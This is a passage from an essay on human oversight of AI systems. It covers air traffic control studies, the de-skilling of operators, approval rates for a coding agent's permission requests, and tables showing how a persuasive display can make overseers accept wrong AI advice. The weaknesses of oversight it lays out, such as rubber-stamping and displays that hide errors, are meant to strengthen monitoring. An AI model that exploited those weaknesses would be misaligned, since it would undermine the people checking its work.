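- The AI was a trainee that acted under human supervision.
- The AI was a manager in full control.

Participants then rated from 1 to 10 how much they trusted the human and the AI, and how much they would blame each for a failure. They blamed the AI more than the human when it was a tool or a manager, and blamed the human more only when the human was supervising an AI trainee.

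Elish's claim therefore does not hold for every arrangement, but it may hold for the one that resembles Article 14. A controller who supervises everything the machine does but never overrules it is in the position that attracted the most blame relative to the machine. However, the study does not show that this blame was unfair. In the trainee scenario, the supervisor had failed to intervene, and participants knew that the supervisor was in control. Elish's argument concerns people who could not realistically have prevented the failure. A test of it would have to vary how much time and information the supervisor had, and see whether blame fell when intervention was nearly impossible. The type of failure also changed along with the AI's role, so the study cannot fully separate their effects on blame.

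Trust followed a different pattern from blame. In air traffic control, where the AI was a tool, initial trust was 8.8 for the human and 6.3 for the AI in the study's regression. After a failure that had since been fixed, trust was 7.3 and 5.0. The human lost slightly more trust but was still trusted more than the AI had been at the start. The paper's discussion section says that the AI lost more trust, which does not match these figures. The research came from Project Bluebird, which NATS helps to run, and one of the researchers works for NATS.

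Europe's pilots and the international pilots' federation want pilots, controllers and engineers who answer for outcomes to keep a matching degree of control over their systems and understanding of them (African Pilot, 2026). According to Halldale's *Heads of Training Push for AI Oversight; EASA Sets Out Its Response*, EASA's first proposal leaves responsibility with the end user at all times. Halldale calls this reassuring, but it might be less so for a controller who has to supervise 25 automated decisions a minute than for someone who fears that the machine will take over.

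### Losing the skill to take over

Overseers' power to override is useful only if they can still do the job themselves. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial plants, explained why this is difficult in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate a task because they think people do it badly, then leave a person to watch the automation and take over when it fails. But people are poor at watching for rare events, and their manual skill declines without practice. When the automation fails, conditions are probably unusual, so the operator needs more skill than normal but has had less practice.

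Bainbridge also argued that operators cannot check a computer's decision by redoing it if the computer decides better or faster than they do, or uses more information. They can judge only whether the result looks acceptable. A controller overseeing an AI that plans the paths of 40 aircraft together is in that position. The controllers who watched Falcon, for example, found its complete plans hard to follow.

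Stopping the system can make matters worse. Mei and colleagues cite estimates that a controller can manage up to about 15 aircraft at once in busy periods. If automation allowed a sector to hold 25 and the controller stopped it, they would have about ten more aircraft than they could manage. Article 14 requires the system to halt in a safe state, but aircraft in flight cannot halt. A centre would have to keep another automatic system ready to take over, or limit traffic to what its staff could handle by hand, which would give up much of the capacity that justified the automation.

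A 2025 medical study by Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues gave some unusually direct support to Bainbridge's concern about skill. It examined colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system for spotting polyps, which are growths in the bowel. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 procedures. After the system was introduced, they used it for some patients and not others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a kind of polyp that can become cancer, in 28.4% of the 795 earlier procedures and 22.4% of the 648 later ones.

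If the doctors had lost skill, about six more patients in every 100 would have gone home with an undetected adenoma. One plausible mechanism is that the doctors had become used to the AI highlighting polyps and searched less actively without it. That would be more a change of habit than a loss of ability, and perhaps easier to reverse.

However, the researchers did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, and other things may have changed at the same time, such as the patients or the number of procedures per doctor. The detection rate with AI in the later period was about 25%, also below the earlier rate without AI. Either the AI did not make up for the doctors' decline, or the later patients had fewer adenomas to find. Three months is a short time for experts to lose a skill they had practised for years. The study is a good reason to monitor unaided performance wherever AI becomes routine,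 but it does not establish how much skill people lose.

Bainbridge recommended that operators take manual control for a short time in every shift or, where that is impossible, train regularly in a simulator. The most reliable systems might need the most training, because their operators would otherwise get the least practice. Article 14 does not mention such practice, but the EASA ethical assessment that Waller presented in November 2025, in *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, includes the risk of de-skilling. Digital Watch reported that de-skilling was also among the main concerns in EASA's survey of aviation professionals.

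### What users of coding agents approve

Many software developers now do this kind of oversight when they use coding agents, which are AI systems that write and change software by themselves, editing files and running commands. Many agents ask the user for permission before taking certain actions, so the user must make a decision every few minutes or even seconds.

In March 2026 Anthropic reported that users of its agent, Claude Code, approve 93% of permission requests. Like response rates to sepsis alerts, this approval rate alone is weak evidence of how well users oversee the agent, because the 7% of requests they refuse could include nearly all the harmful ones or hardly any.

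People oversee an AI agent differently as they gain experience with it. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, a study by Anthropic, compared users by the number of sessions they had completed. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent work without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between the user's messages), compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions.

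Anthropic interprets this as a change of method, from approving each action in advance to watching the work and stepping in when needed. A developer who has seen an agent run the same tests 500 times gains little from approving the next run. The British controllers described a similar approach, trusting their tools almost completely in some situations and watching closely in others.

There are less flattering explanations. Anyone who approves nearly all of dozens of requests a day will be tempted to stop reading them, so letting the agent continue without asking may only formalise what the user was already doing. Interruptions are not necessarily good oversight, because users may interrupt to add a requirement or correct a misunderstanding rather than to prevent harm. An agent that works for longer without asking also leaves more time in each turn for an interruption. People who disliked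 the agent had probably stopped using it long before their 750th session, so the experienced group may always have been more trusting. Anthropic sells the agent and benefits if customers are comfortable giving it more freedom, though it also published the 93% figure.

To find out which explanation is right, a developer of such agents would need to know how often users approve requests they should refuse. Anthropic reported an approval rate and an interruption rate, but neither measures this.

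### Two overseers with the same acceptance rate

Two overseers might each review 1,000 recommendations from the same AI system, 900 of them right and 100 wrong. If each accepts 900 recommendations, both have a 90% acceptance rate.

| | Advice right | Advice wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer A accepts | 880 | 20 |
| Overseer A rejects | 20 | 80 |
| Overseer B accepts | 810 | 90 |
| Overseer B rejects | 90 | 10 |

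Overseer A stops 80 of the 100 mistakes. Overseer B stops 10, as many as someone would stop by rejecting one recommendation in ten at random. If rejecting a right recommendation does 1 point of harm, through delay, and accepting a wrong one does 10, Overseer A's errors do 220 points of harm and Overseer B's do 990. With no overseer, the system's 100 mistakes would do 1,000. B's work on all 1,000 cases therefore prevents only 10 points of harm, before counting B's salary. If accepting a wrong recommendation did less than nine times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the organisation would do better without B.

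Overseer B could still pass many checks of human oversight, because B has the power to override and uses it 100 times, which looks like evidence of independence. A manager who compared only acceptance rates would have no reason to prefer A. A published acceptance rate for SMART's recommendations would have the same weakness.

The same method can test whether designing for acceptance conflicts with oversight. Suppose the organisation has hired Overseer A and is considering three changes. The first is a more polished display that presents recommendations with more certainty, which makes A more willing to accept all of them. The second is a display that shows the reasons behind each recommendation, which makes mistakes easier to spot. The third is to improve the AI so that only 50 of its 1,000 recommendations are wrong, while A's ability to tell right recommendations from wrong ones stays the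 same.

| Change | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Acceptance rate | Cost of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 880 of 900 | 20 of 100 | 90% | 220 |
| More persuasive display | 890 of 900 | 60 of 100 | 95% | 610 |
| Mistakes easier to spot | 895 of 900 | 5 of 100 | 90% | 55 |
| Better advice | 929 of 950 | 10 of 50 | 94% | 121 |

The persuasive display produces the highest acceptance rate but the worst result, while the display that exposes mistakes produces the best result without changing the acceptance rate. Better advice raises acceptance and improves the result. Designing for acceptance therefore conflicts with oversight when it makes users more likely to accept wrong advice, and a designer who measures only overall acceptance cannot tell when this happens. Matching advice to the user's own style, as in the MUFASA experiments, carries this risk if the match hides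 an error the user would also have made.

Better advice may not help. If Bainbridge was right, overseers become less watchful as mistakes become rarer. Suppose A catches only 60% of the improved system's mistakes instead of 80%. A then accepts 20 of the 50 wrong recommendations, and the cost is back to about 220. The organisation is no safer, even though the developers have halved the error rate and A is happier with the tool and accepts more of its advice. If A caught fewer than 60% of the mistakes, the organisation would be worse off than before the improvement.

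The tables also leave out mistakes that never reach the overseer. *Collaboration with Automation* (Drogoul and Palanque, 2024) describes an AI system for spotting debris on runways that, in one test, correctly detected 1,566 objects, reported 134 that were not there and missed 215. An approval step is the wrong kind of oversight for a system whose worst failure is missing an object, because a person who checked every detection could catch all 134 false ones but would still leave 215 objects on the runway. Someone would have to search the runway without the system's help to find those.

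An organisation can measure how overseers respond to wrong advice (the right-hand column of the table) by planting mistakes. Airport security already does something similar by adding fake images of weapons to the X-rays that screeners examine. If an overseer catches 32 of 40 planted mistakes, the estimated catch rate is 80%, give or take about 12 percentage points. The planted mistakes have to resemble the AI's real ones, which is difficult when nobody has yet seen its worst mistakes. They also have to be rare, or overseers will watch more closely than they would in ordinary work. Nobody should plant wrong advice in live air traffic, so controllers would take such tests in a simulator, where they know that no aircraft is in danger.
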